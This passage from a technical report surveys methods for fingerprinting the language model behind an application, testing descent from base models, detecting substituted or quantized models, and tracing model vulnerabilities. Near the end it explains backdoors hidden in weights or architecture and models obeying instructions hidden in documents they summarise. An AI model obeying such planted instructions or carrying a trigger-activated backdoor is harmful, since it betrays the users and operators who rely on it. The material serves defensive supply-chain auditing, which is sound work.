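LLMmap's questions stand out in an application that handles only one topic. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) checked the eight questions against 18 system prompts, and a commercial filter flagged 133 of the 144 combinations as off-topic. A separate filter classed four of the eight questions as attempts to bypass safeguards. If an application blocks a question, the investigator gets the filter's reply instead of the model's.

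AdaptPrint writes new questions for each application. For a shopping assistant, it might ask for a comparison of two products that takes several constraints into account. Only 3 of its 54 questions were off-topic. It then compares the application with every candidate model in three ways:

1. **Direct.** Each candidate answers the same question as the application.
2. **Continuation.** Each candidate receives the beginning of the application's answer and continues it. AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the application actually wrote next.
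3. **Follow-up.** The application and each candidate answer a second question, with the first question and the application's answer as context.

The last two methods work because a model usually assigns higher probability to its own writing than to another model's. Li and colleagues tested this on four small models, with 50 answers from each, and each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own answers. A long passage of the application's text may also reduce the influence of the hidden system prompt, since the candidate model then has most of the same context as the application's model.

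For each comparison, AdaptPrint averages two measures of similarity. One is the cosine between the embeddings of the two answers, which reflects their meaning. The other is the number of short word sequences that both answers contain, divided by the number that appear in either. AdaptPrint tries the continuation from three starting points and keeps the two highest scores. It adds these to the direct and follow-up scores and selects the candidate with the highest total.

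The researchers tested 12 target models with each of the 18 system prompts, for 216 cases. AdaptPrint ranked the right model first among 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases and in the top five in 92.1%. With one question instead of three, it was right 56% to 66% of the time, depending on the question. LLMmap was right 36.6% of the time on the same test.

That figure is best compared with LLMmap's 81% in open-set mode, because Li and colleagues matched its signatures against a library instead of training it to choose among the 27 candidates. They also built the library with a single general system prompt, whereas LLMmap's developers recommend averaging over several. When Li and colleagues used signatures from the other 17 system prompts and only 12 candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4% and AdaptPrint 87.0%. Ten of the system prompts imitated real services and were mostly several times longer than those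 in LLMmap's own test, which probably explains some of the remaining gap between LLMmap's results in the two tests. Both outside tests suggest that LLMmap's original 95% is too high for real applications. AdaptPrint's 80.6% comes from its own developers and may also fall in outside tests.

AdaptPrint did worst on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which it identified in fewer than 10 of 18 cases. As a candidate, MiMo tends to write long answers, which lower its score on the measure of shared word sequences. For example, if the application's answer contains 100 sequences and MiMo's contains 300, of which 60 match, MiMo scores 60 / (100 + 300 − 60) = 0.18. A different model whose answer has 100 sequences and 40 matches scores 40 / (100 + 100 − 40) = 0.25 and ranks higher.

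Dividing by the application's 100 sequences instead would give MiMo 0.6 and the other model 0.4. When the researchers tried this, MiMo's result rose to 13 of 18. But using it for every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4%, presumably because long answers then match almost anything. The same change of denominator had helped DeeperBin find libraries inside larger files, so a correction that works for code may not work for answers.

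To detect when a model isn't among the candidates, AdaptPrint checks whether the gap between the two highest scores is below a threshold. If it is, AdaptPrint doesn't name a model. For example, scores of 0.700 and 0.695 give no match with a threshold of 0.01. A higher threshold rejects more unlisted models but also more correct matches. Two models from the same family could both score highly, so this rule may also reject cases in which the family is clear.

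Most of the "services" in the study were models that the researchers called through OpenRouter with system prompts they had collected. The only real application was a Python chatbot on the platform Poe, whose developer publicly names GPT-4o mini as its model. AdaptPrint identified it correctly, but one correct identification is little evidence of accuracy on commercial products. The method also relies on the same model answering each question and its follow-up, which may not happen in applications that route requests between models.

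With AdaptPrint, an investigator sends the application only six messages, and the whole test costs about $0.04. However, each candidate model has to respond to the application's own text, so nobody can collect its answers in advance. AdaptPrint therefore can't test for a model that its provider has retired unless somebody still has the weights, whereas a stored LLMmap signature remains usable.

### Testing for descent from a base model

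A fine-tune may not be on any list, and its answers can differ from its base model's. Pasquini and colleagues compared the signatures of five fine-tunes with that of their base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The closest was an "abliterated" version, altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, which still answered the other questions much as the base model did. The furthest was UltraMedical, trained on medical data, which described itself as a digital assistant from OpenAI and worded its refusals differently.

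AdaptPrint did somewhat better on two other fine-tunes of the same base, one for medicine and one for reasoning. Over six sampling settings each, it ranked the base first in 8 of 12 cases and in the top five in 11. Because these results cover only two fine-tunes of one base, it is hard to say how well the method would work on others.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for descent itself. One of their examples is an organisation whose security audit finds a problem in a base model, and which then has to find the models in use that derive from it. Their test needs only the first token of each answer:

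1. Choose random short prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless because almost every model continues with "be".
2. Send them to the unknown model, the suspected base, and a set of control models that are certainly not its ancestors.
3. For the base and for each control, calculate how often its next token matches the unknown model's:

agreement = number of matching tokens / number of prompts

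4. Check whether the agreement with the base is significantly higher than with every control.

Suppose the unknown model agrees with the base on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.00000003, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the unknown model agreed with the base on only 520, the p-value would be about 0.19, which is too high to indicate a link. When there are many controls, Nikolić and colleagues apply a correction that keeps the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%.

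This p-value is weaker evidence than the one from Zhu and colleagues' test on weights, which is valid for any two models that started from independent random weights. The p-value here shows only that the unknown model agrees with the suspected base more than with the controls. Two medical models trained separately on similar data, for example, might agree more with each other than with general-purpose controls. The test can also miss a real match if a control secretly descends from the same base, because that control will also agree closely with the unknown model. Using more prompts doesn't fix either problem.

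The team tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, using every pre-trained model in each collection as a control, regardless of subject. Precision was 90% to 95% and recall was 80% to 90%. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind most commercial chatbots. Precision would be lower in a search where few of the tested models had a parent among the candidates.

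### Stemma

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) later ran the test by Nikolić and colleagues on larger models in more realistic conditions, where it often did no better than chance. They attribute this to the format of the prompts. A pre-trained base model continues the text it receives, while a hosted chat model receives the text inside a chat wrapper, which changes the first token of the answer even when the two models are closely related.

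Their own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't need to compare the wording of answers. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which copies descend from which. Stemma uses shared mistakes. Many good models choose the correct answer to a question, so agreement on it is weak evidence of a connection. A connection is much more likely if two models choose the same unusual wrong answers on dozens of questions.

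To build a fingerprint of a base model, the researchers start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge. They ask each question four times and rotate the options, so that every option appears once as A, B, C and D. They keep a question only if:

- the base chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations;
- on average, it gives this option at least as high a probability as the best alternative;
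- an unrelated model chooses it in fewer than half of the rotations.

They rank the remaining questions, favouring those where the base strongly prefers its wrong answer and the unrelated model rarely shares it, and keep the best 40. The unknown model then answers these 40 in all four rotations, and its score is

score = answers that match the base's choice / 160

In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the base model on 39 of the 40 selected questions. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched the base model on 10, as expected from random guessing among four options. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the two models matched it on 32 and 21, so most of the separation comes from the selection of questions.

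The main test covered 56 public models with up to 14 billion parameters, in seven families that included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. Zhang and colleagues compared 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The table gives the AUC for separating the two groups, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Type of base and prompt | AUC of the test by Nikolić and colleagues | AUC of Stemma |
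|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained base, usual format for each model | 0.461 | 0.964 |
| Instruction-tuned base, usual format for each model | 0.722 | 0.970 |
| All bases, plain text for every model | 0.988 | 0.965 |

The test by Nikolić and colleagues works very well if the investigator can send plain text to every model. But a chat service usually adds the wrapper itself, so one of the first two rows applies.

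Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs when the threshold was set so that 1% of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged. It found 93.5% in a second test, which added system prompts, role-play, retrieval and different sampling settings. The 1% figure is not very precise, because it corresponds to only about seven unrelated pairs in the main test. An investigator would also have to set the threshold before knowing which pairs were related.

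Building a fingerprint requires the base model's probabilities for each option, so Stemma suits open-weight bases, or closed ones whose developer cooperates. The unknown model only has to return text, but it must answer 160 general-knowledge questions, and a support assistant that rejects off-topic messages would probably refuse most of them. Because the questions are public, a vendor could train its model to answer them differently. A private set would make this harder.

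Stemma counts any two models from the same family as related, including two fine-tunes of one base. A high score therefore doesn't show which model is the parent.

### Detecting a changed or substituted model

A provider can advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways for a customer to detect this, and focuses on the hardest case, where the provider serves a quantized copy of the advertised model.

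Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style could not tell original models from copies quantized to 8-bit precision. The team trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, and all 32 results were between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. In earlier work that the team cites, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different companies' models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Writing style therefore makes a swap to an unrelated model easy to detect and a swap to a smaller model in the same series harder, but it gives almost no sign of quantization.

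Asking the model doesn't help either. The models usually gave at most their family and developer, and fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision produced a reliable answer. When a system prompt identified other companies' models as Llama, most of them repeated the claim, although some occasionally contradicted it.

Model equality testing is a statistical method for this problem. The investigator collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the advertised model, and calculates

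difference = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the service match in 10 positions on average, two from the copy also match in 10, and an answer from the service and one from the copy match in 7. The difference is then 10 + 10 − 2 × 7 = 6. If the service and the copy run the same model, the difference should be close to 0. The investigator then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance produces.

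For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually not much more than the 5% expected from false alarms. It worked better on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but when the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the quantized copy, detection fell to about 5%.

An investigator can also mistake one model for two, because companies can run the same weights with different software. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to hosted versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and to copies on their own machines, with all randomness switched off, and the answers never matched exactly. Comparing a service's new answers with its own older ones is therefore a more reliable way to check whether it has changed, though a software update could still look like a new model.

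Test scores weren't sensitive enough either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

The best evidence came from log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to its tokens. These depend closely on the weights, so they can reveal even quantization, although different hardware and software also cause small shifts. Many providers don't return them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. The investigator also needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison, which rules out closed models.

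A provider that wants to prove what it serves can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can certify which software and weights it has loaded. This reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3%. The method works only if the provider agrees to offer it, and the customer then has to trust the hardware maker instead of the provider.

### False alarms among 200 applications

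Suppose that the company with 200 applications, 10 of which contain the flawed model, uses a test that detects the model in 95% of the applications that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. On average, it will raise

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms
- 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false alarms

Half of the alarms are false, although the test is right 95% of the time both for applications that use the model and for those that don't. Applications without the model are 19 times as common, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces as many alarms as correctly flagging 95% of the applications that use it.

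The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common the model is. The table also includes Stemma's results from its main test, assuming that they held for real applications:

| Test | Alarms that are right if 10 of 200 contain the model | Alarms that are right if 2 of 200 contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, 5% false alarms | 50% | 16% |
| Detects 87.8%, 1% false alarms (Stemma) | 82% | 47% |

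Stemma misses more affected applications, but its alarms are much more likely to be correct. For rare models, lowering the false-alarm rate usually improves precision far more than raising the detection rate.

LLMmap's 95.3% is its accuracy in choosing among 42 listed models, not a detection rate for one model against everything else, so it can't be used directly in this calculation. When LLMmap misidentifies a listed model, it could name any of the 41 others. If errors were spread evenly, it would wrongly name one particular flawed model only about 0.1% of the time, or about 0.2 false alarms among 190 applications.

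Models that aren't in the database can cause more false alarms. Suppose 60 of the 190 applications run such models, and LLMmap matches a tenth of them to the flawed model, perhaps because the flawed model has many relatives. That would add about six false alarms. LLMmap's second classifier predicts whether a model is in the database and is right 82% of the time. If it is equally accurate for listed and unlisted models, it could reduce these six false alarms to about one, but it would also reject 18% of the correct matches, reducing the true alarms from 9.5 to about 7.8.

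As with the clues about Ox Alpha, a second test helps most if its errors differ from the first test's. If a second test had the same 95% and 5% rates and were independent of the first, about 9.0 true alarms and 0.5 false ones would remain after both. Token counts are a better second test than more questions of the same kind, because an unrelated model with a similar style could cause a false match on both sets of questions.

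The company can also ask the vendors. Even when half of the alarms are false, the first test cuts the number of vendors to question from 200 to about 19, but it misses an average of one in twenty affected applications.

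## Attributing inherited, partly reused and mixed models

Matching an application's model to a family can still leave hundreds of candidates. Lee (2026) reports in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* that Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August, and that 46.8% of them, about 860, were built on Alibaba's Qwen. These models don't all share one base, because Qwen comes in several generations and sizes. But a scanner that reports only "Qwen" is little help in tracing a flaw specific to one fine-tune.

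Code scanners have a similar problem when one project contains a copy of another, as LLVM does with zlib. BinaryAI solves it by crediting each function to the library where it first appeared. Whether this would work for models depends on how closely a model resembles a program.

### How far the comparison with code goes

| In compiled code | In models | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
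| Function | Tensor | Fine-tuning can change every tensor a little, which leaves no untouched part to match |
| Compiler setting | Quantization | Quantization discards information, and the result can look like a light fine-tune |
| Library copied into another project | Weights inherited from a base model | A fine-tune inherits the whole model, so the base and all its fine-tunes match |
| Common algorithm | Features that most models share | Nobody can recognise these by reading them, only by measuring unrelated models |
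| Library that mixes versions | Merged model | Each file comes from one version, but each merged weight can blend several models |
| Same library in two places | Several models in one application | A server can choose a different model for each request |

Distillation and unannounced changes to a hosted model aren't in the table, because neither puts a copied component into the application.

The first row matters most. A developer who copies a library usually leaves most of its functions unchanged, so a scanner can count the matching functions and ignore the rest of the program. After full fine-tuning, there may be no exact matches to count, and no boundary separates the base model from the vendor's own work. The comparison with libraries holds better when a vendor ships a base model with a separate adapter, because the base's tensors are unchanged and their hashes still match.

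A model's parent can still be easy to identify after quantization. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compares them with samples from 37 base models. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

Quantization makes it hard to tell whether a model has also been fine-tuned. modelDNA labels a 4-bit copy as a fine-tune, with a note that it may be only a quantized copy. It made the opposite mistake with Nous-Hermes-Llama-2-7B, a real fine-tune whose weights had barely changed. The subspace alignment score from Chen and colleagues has the same weakness. Three real fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B scored between 0.356 and 0.360 against their base, almost the same as a 4-bit copy of another Qwen model.

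### Features that unrelated models share

In July 2025, an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that the group put the usual correlation between unrelated models at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which made 0.927 look very suspicious. Huawei denied the accusation.

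Chen and colleagues later ran the same method on 27 pairs of unrelated models. Five pairs scored above 0.927, including Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that Huawei copied Qwen. As in the Solar Open dispute, the accusers had underestimated how similar unrelated models can look.

Removing shared features can help a lot. DeeperBin ignores connecting code that appears in many libraries, and Stemma drops questions that an unrelated model gets wrong in the same way as the base. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each stage of Stemma's selection contributes, using 40 questions each time and a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of unrelated pairs:

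| How Stemma chose the 40 questions | Related pairs found |
|---|---|
| At random | 14% |
| At random from those the base model got wrong | 44% |
| Also without unstable answers and widely shared mistakes | 67% |
| The highest-ranked of the remaining questions | 88% |

The choice of unrelated model for the comparison made little difference. Stemma still found 86% of related pairs with one alternative to the default and 88% with another.

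But this filter can't distinguish between related models. Heron-7B's fine-tunes inherit many of its unusual mistakes, so a question that separates Heron-7B from unrelated models may not separate triage-chat from another of its fine-tunes.

### A first-appearance filter for models

Suppose an application ships a model file, X, that matches Heron-7B and 40 of its fine-tunes almost equally well. A filter adapted from code could work like this:

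1. **Find the origin.** Use release dates and declared parents to identify the model that the other 40 came from.
2. **Check it against the weights.** Confirm that this model is in the position that a common ancestor should occupy.
3. **Subtract it.** Compare X's difference from the base with each fine-tune's difference from the base.

This is a proposal. Researchers have tested parts of it, but the studies described here don't test the whole sequence.

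In the first step, the database lists Heron-7B's release date as 10 February 2026, earlier than any of the fine-tunes. If Heron-7B is listed as the base for 25 of the 40 fine-tunes and the field is blank for the rest, the filter attributes the shared weights to Heron-7B.

BinaryAI can drop LLVM and stop at this point, because functions copied from zlib are no evidence that a program contains the rest of LLVM. For X, the filter has identified the family's original model, but dropping all 40 fine-tunes would be a mistake because X could be a renamed copy of one of them.

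#### Checking the base

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify the base model from the weights alone. It works because fine-tuning on different data usually moves the weights in nearly unrelated directions.

If the base is at the point (0, 0) and two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions from the base to the fine-tunes are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. The directions from the first fine-tune to the base and to the other fine-tune partly align, so their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For each model, the method averages this cosine over every pair of the other models, then selects the model with the lowest average as the base.

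The researchers tested this on 176 language models in 16 families. Plain cosine found the base in 15 families, and a version that compares only the strongest directions of change found all 16. Choosing the model with the smallest average distance to the others was right in 13. MoTHer, the method based on kurtosis, was right in only three, although it had done well in its developers' tests, which mostly used image classifiers.

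The method also tolerated some errors in the first step. When the team added one unrelated model to a family, the method still found the base in all 22 trials. It was also right for all three families in which the team had quantized every model to 8 bits. However, the team checked the results against what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face. Most of the families also consisted of a base and its direct fine-tunes, and longer chains may be harder.

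#### Separating the fine-tunes

Here is the third step with four weights from each model:

| Model | Weights | Difference from Heron-7B | Similarity to X, whole weights | Similarity to X, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-7B | 0.50, −0.20, 0.30, 0.10 | None | 0.999 | Not defined |
| triage-chat | 0.52, −0.20, 0.29, 0.10 | 0.02, 0, −0.01, 0 | 1.000 | 0.91 |
| legal-chat | 0.50, −0.18, 0.30, 0.11 | 0, 0.02, 0, 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.18 |
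| X | 0.52, −0.20, 0.29, 0.11 | 0.02, 0, −0.01, 0.01 | | |

Comparing the whole weights hardly distinguishes the candidates because nearly all of the similarity comes from the base model, Heron-7B. Once the filter subtracts the base, X is much closer to triage-chat.

With billions of weights, the separation should usually be wider than in this small example. In the 16 families, the average cosine between two fine-tunes' differences from their base was 0.023. If X's difference from Heron-7B has a cosine near 0.023 with those of all 40 fine-tunes, X is probably a separate fine-tune. If the cosine with one of them is 0.91, X almost certainly shares some training with that fine-tune.

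Bin Adil and Aamir tried a similar comparison on AlphaMonarch-7B, which its maker had trained from Monarch-7B. Out of three candidates, their tool gave Monarch-7B a weight of 1.000 and the two decoys about 0. This is encouraging, but it is only one case.

The vendor's own training makes the link harder to see. Suppose triage-chat's training moved the weights a distance u from the base, and the vendor then moved them a further distance v in an unrelated direction. The cosine between X's difference and triage-chat's is

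u / √(u² + v²)

This is 0.71 if v equals u, 0.32 if v is three times u, and 0.10 if v is ten times u. Even 0.10 is above the typical background of about 0.02, but some pairs of separate fine-tunes score well above that average.

The direction of the change is essential here because several models can be the same distance from the base. Tulu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B from the research institute Ai2, has three published training stages. All three had a subspace alignment score, the measure from Chen and colleagues, between 0.783 and 0.787 against the base.

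A high cosine still doesn't show whether X came from triage-chat or triage-chat came from X, though release dates may settle that. The two may also be siblings, with neither derived from the other. Li, Zeng and colleagues' method distinguished parent-child pairs from sibling pairs with 82.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of pair, where guessing would give 50%. The method is much more reliable at identifying the base.

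### Ancestors that nobody released

Suppose northlab trained a chat version of Heron-7B and licensed it privately to two companies. Clinicsoft turned it into triage-chat and published the result. The other company turned it into X. Both models contain the results of northlab's private training as well as their makers' own.

If all three rounds of training moved the weights equally far in unrelated directions, the cosine between the two differences is 0.5. The filter would label X a descendant of triage-chat, and the release dates would seem to support this. If somebody then found a flaw in clinicsoft's medical training data, a scanner would wrongly flag X. The filter for code makes the same kind of error when zlib is missing from the database.

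Witness Overlap always selects one of the models it receives as the base, even if the real base isn't among them. If the fine-tunes all moved equally far from the base in unrelated directions, each would score about 0.5, far above the score expected for a real base. An investigator could therefore treat a lowest score near 0.5 as evidence that the base is missing, but this rule needs testing. It would fail if one fine-tune had moved only a tenth as far as the others, because that fine-tune would score about 0.01 and be mistaken for the base.

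When Bin Adil and Aamir left AlphaMonarch's true parent off the list of candidates but included older ancestors, their tool gave one grandparent a weight of 0.44. The tool correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but someone who looked only at the weights could have mistaken them for a merge recipe. Even with a complete list, it is very hard to tell apart the contributions of two of the models that went into Monarch-7B, because their differences from their base correlated at 0.987.

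### Merged models

TIVER could assign each libxml2 file in ReactOS to one of six versions. A merged model usually can't be divided that way, because each of its weights may be an average of the corresponding weights in several models.

Similarity scores make merged models look easier to trace than they are. In *AttnDiff* (2026), a study of a method that compares models' attention patterns, Tang and colleagues used EvoLLM-JP-7B, which combines a Japanese model with two mathematics models. The cosine similarity between its weights and those of each ingredient was about 0.999, and AttnDiff's own scores were 0.956 or higher. But all three ingredients descend from Mistral-7B, and another Mistral fine-tune that had no part in the merge would probably score highly too. These results show that the methods can still recognise the family, but not that they can identify the ingredients.

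Chen and colleagues merged two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The merged model had a subspace alignment of 0.978 and 0.972 with the two fine-tunes and 0.965 with the base. These scores correctly rank both fine-tunes above the base, but the gaps are too small to rely on.

Subtracting the base works better here as well. If a merge takes a share αᵢ from each parent, then

merged − base ≈ Σ αᵢ × (parentᵢ − base)

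Suppose two weights in parent 1 differ from the base by (0.02, 0), and the same weights in parent 2 differ by (0, 0.03). If the merged model differs by (0.012, 0.012), parent 1's share is 0.012 / 0.02 = 60% and parent 2's is 0.012 / 0.03 = 40%. modelDNA samples about half a million weights for each kind of matrix and finds the shares that give the smallest total squared error.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked this against merges whose makers had published the recipe. For Monarch-7B, the results were very close:

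| Ingredient of Monarch-7B | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

In another merge, NeuralPipe-7B, the shares varied by layer. The recovered shares correlated with the published ones at 0.999 in the attention matrices and 0.970 in the feed-forward blocks.

The tool is less good at detecting that a model is a merge. To call a model a merge, it requires a mixture of parents to reduce the error left by the best single parent by at least 30%. The reduction was 78% for NeuralPipe but only 22% for Monarch, so the tool labelled Monarch "ambiguous" despite recovering the shares almost exactly. A threshold low enough to include Monarch could also misclassify ordinary fine-tunes, which can reach about 25% by chance. The method is most useful when an investigator already suspects a merge and has all the likely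 parents.

A merged model's parents are harder to recognise from its answers. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) reports that merged models generally perform between their parents, so a test that looks for one parent's typical answers may find only some of them. In the AttnDiff study, LLMmap gave the merged model EvoLLM-JP-7B similarity scores of 0.77 to 0.83 with its three parents. Without scores for Mistral fine-tunes outside the merge, it is hard to say whether these are high enough to identify the parents.

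An honest vendor may also have trouble recording a merge. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for documenting how software was built, can't represent AI lineages that have several parents and cross organisations. However, the `ancestors` field in CycloneDX can list more than one base model.

### Reuse of a single part

A vendor can also reuse one component of an existing model and train the rest. A model that handles images usually connects an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to a language model. The original version of LLaVA, for example, used OpenAI's CLIP as its image encoder and left CLIP's weights unchanged.

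Suppose a vendor trains its own language model with 30 billion weights and adds someone else's image encoder with 600 million. The encoder makes up only about 2% of the finished model (0.6 / 30.6), so a similarity score for the whole model would be close to zero, and the scanner would report that the vendor had trained everything. LibRARIAN misses libraries inside larger files for the same reason. The same solution works here, which is to give the encoder its own database entry and divide the number of matching weights by the number in the encoder, so that the score is 100%.

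If the vendor left the encoder unchanged, hashing each tensor is enough to find it. Models are most like code in this case, but the problem of internal clones also returns, because an encoder from CLIP would match both CLIP and every image model that had copied it. The original first-appearance filter should work well here. The scanner can attribute the encoder to CLIP and drop LLaVA, unless the language part also matches LLaVA.

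Copied layers are harder to find when the vendor has rearranged them. Upstage made SOLAR-10.7B, an earlier model than Solar Open, by stacking layers 9 to 32 of Mistral-7B on top of layers 1 to 24, for a total of 48, and then training the result further. modelDNA found no match because it stops comparing layer by layer when two models have different numbers of layers. The tool reports this mismatch as the reason, so a careful user wouldn't take the result as proof that the models are independent.

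A method that compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other should do better. Zhu and colleagues' second test, which matched the layers of a pruned Llama model to those of the original, is a natural candidate, but they tested it on removed layers rather than duplicated ones.

A vendor can also copy much more than it admits. Bin Adil and Aamir mention Llama3-V, an image-and-language project that turned out in June 2024 to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both derive from Llama 3, so a scanner that attributed their shared language weights to Llama 3 would have been correct but would have missed the copying.

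### Distilled models

The closest equivalent of distillation in software is studying what a program does and writing a new one that behaves the same way. The new program contains none of the old code, so composition analysis finds nothing. Similarly, comparing a distilled model's weights with those of other models reveals only the model its developers started from, if there was one, not the teacher.

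FuseLLM-7B illustrates this. Its developers started with Llama 2 and trained it to imitate the combined predictions of Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture as Llama, but its developers trained it separately. *AttnDiff* reports how similar FuseLLM is to each of its three sources:

| Method | Llama 2 | OpenLLaMA | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | 1.000 | 0.019 | 0.000 |
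| LLMmap | 0.951 | 0.574 | 0.241 |
| REEF | 1.000 | 0.671 | 0.620 |
| AttnDiff | 0.996 | 0.795 | 0.785 |

Comparing weights identifies only Llama 2. REEF's scores for the other two models are within the range that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models. AttnDiff's scores of almost 0.8 look more promising, but the comparison doesn't include a model unrelated to FuseLLM, which might also score 0.8.

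Good results on "distilled" models can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues included six in their test of Stemma, and counted each as a relative of the model whose weights it started from. One is a version of Mistral-7B that learned from a DeepSeek-R1 model. Linking it to Mistral counts as a success, but linking it to its DeepSeek teacher wouldn't. Stemma's high accuracy is therefore no evidence that it can identify a distilled model's teacher.

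A model's answers about its own identity aren't reliable evidence of a teacher either. Phi-3-mini might have called itself GPT-4 only because its training data included GPT-4 answers that people had posted online. For now, a developer's documentation is usually the best evidence, and behavioural similarity can give an investigator a reason to ask for it.

### Applications with several models

An application that ships several model files is easy to handle, because the scanner can identify each file separately and report all of them.

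Identifying the models is much harder when they run on a server. Bhardwaj and Mishra describe a support chatbot that sends simple questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and difficult ones to GPT-4. They also describe chains, in which one model's output becomes another's input, and systems in which a separate program edits the answer before the customer sees it. They expect all three setups to make identification harder, but they didn't test any of them.

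If a server routes requests at random, an investigator can calculate the risk of missing a model. If 10% of requests go to the flawed model, the chance that eight questions all go to other models is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With 30 questions, it is 4%. But real routers usually choose by difficulty, cost or subject, so this calculation can understate the risk. A short question about the model's identity might go to the cheapest model every time, however often the investigator repeats it.

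The investigator should therefore vary the requests, which could include long documents, difficult calculations, code and images, as well as the simple questions that customers ask most often. The investigator should also analyse the answers separately at first. LLMmap combines eight answers into one signature, and if five come from one model and three from another, the signature may resemble neither model, or happen to resemble a third.

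Token counts could help sort the answers. If the chat wrapper adds 40 tokens to some requests and 75 to others, the application probably uses at least two configurations, and the investigator can run an identification test on each group of answers. This sorting would not separate two models that share a tokenizer and wrapper, and it would split the answers of a single model that runs with two different system prompts.

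This wouldn't work for a chain of models. If one model summarizes a customer's document and a second rewrites the summary, the wording comes mostly from the second. A test based on answers could correctly identify the second model without detecting the first, even though the first reads the document and might follow malicious instructions hidden in it.

Identifying a model in a hosted application gives a result that holds only for the date and the kind of request the investigator tested, because the operator can change any of the application's models without sending users new software. A library inside an installed program stays the same until somebody replaces the file, so an old scan remains valid for that copy.

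## Tracing known vulnerabilities from the model to the application

Once a scanner has identified an ordinary library and its version, a buyer can usually look up the known flaws in the NVD. For a model, the buyer has to search several databases and may find a record only for one of the model's ancestors. Whether the application has the flaw too depends on where the flaw is.

### Four kinds of model vulnerability

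**Unsafe file loading.** Some model files can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens them. The best-known example is pickle, the Python format behind many older PyTorch files. An attack needs both a malicious file and a loading program that runs its code, so both need to be recorded. CVE-2025-1550 describes a flaw that let Keras, a machine-learning library, run code from a specially made model file. Other databases list suspicious files. The fix is to update the loading program or convert the model to a format such as Safetensors, which doesn't store executable code.

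A fine-tuner normally saves the new weights to a new file, which wouldn't contain the old file's malicious code. But opening the old file may already have compromised the fine-tuner's computer.

**Backdoors.** A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one in the weights by tampering with the training data, or in the architecture by adding hidden operations. A useful record includes the commit or hash of the affected weights. Replacing the model is usually the only fix.

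A **behavioural weakness** is something harmful that a model does reliably and that other people can reproduce, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document it is summarising. The record of a weakness is a test result, so it should include the exact model, the settings and the failure rate. A newer version may fail less often, but few such weaknesses disappear completely.

The programs that load a model and answer requests have ordinary bugs. Before version 1.3.0, Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had one that let outsiders run code on the server without logging in (CVE-2025-3248). Attackers can also tamper with the software before users install it. Early in 2026, attackers published a release of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to models, with a backdoor that stole cloud credentials and other secrets (Cesarano and Monperrus). These flaws don't depend on the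 model's ancestry, so the buyer needs to know the software's version to trace them.

Here is what to expect when someone alters a flawed model:

| Kind of flaw | Fine-tune | Quantized copy | Converted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe file loading | Usually gone if saved to a new file | Usually gone if saved to a new file | Gone if the new format can't hold code |
| Backdoor in the weights | Sometimes remains | Usually remains, but may behave differently | Remains |
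| Backdoor in the architecture | Remains if the architecture is the same | Remains if the architecture is the same | Depends on whether the converter copies the hidden operations |
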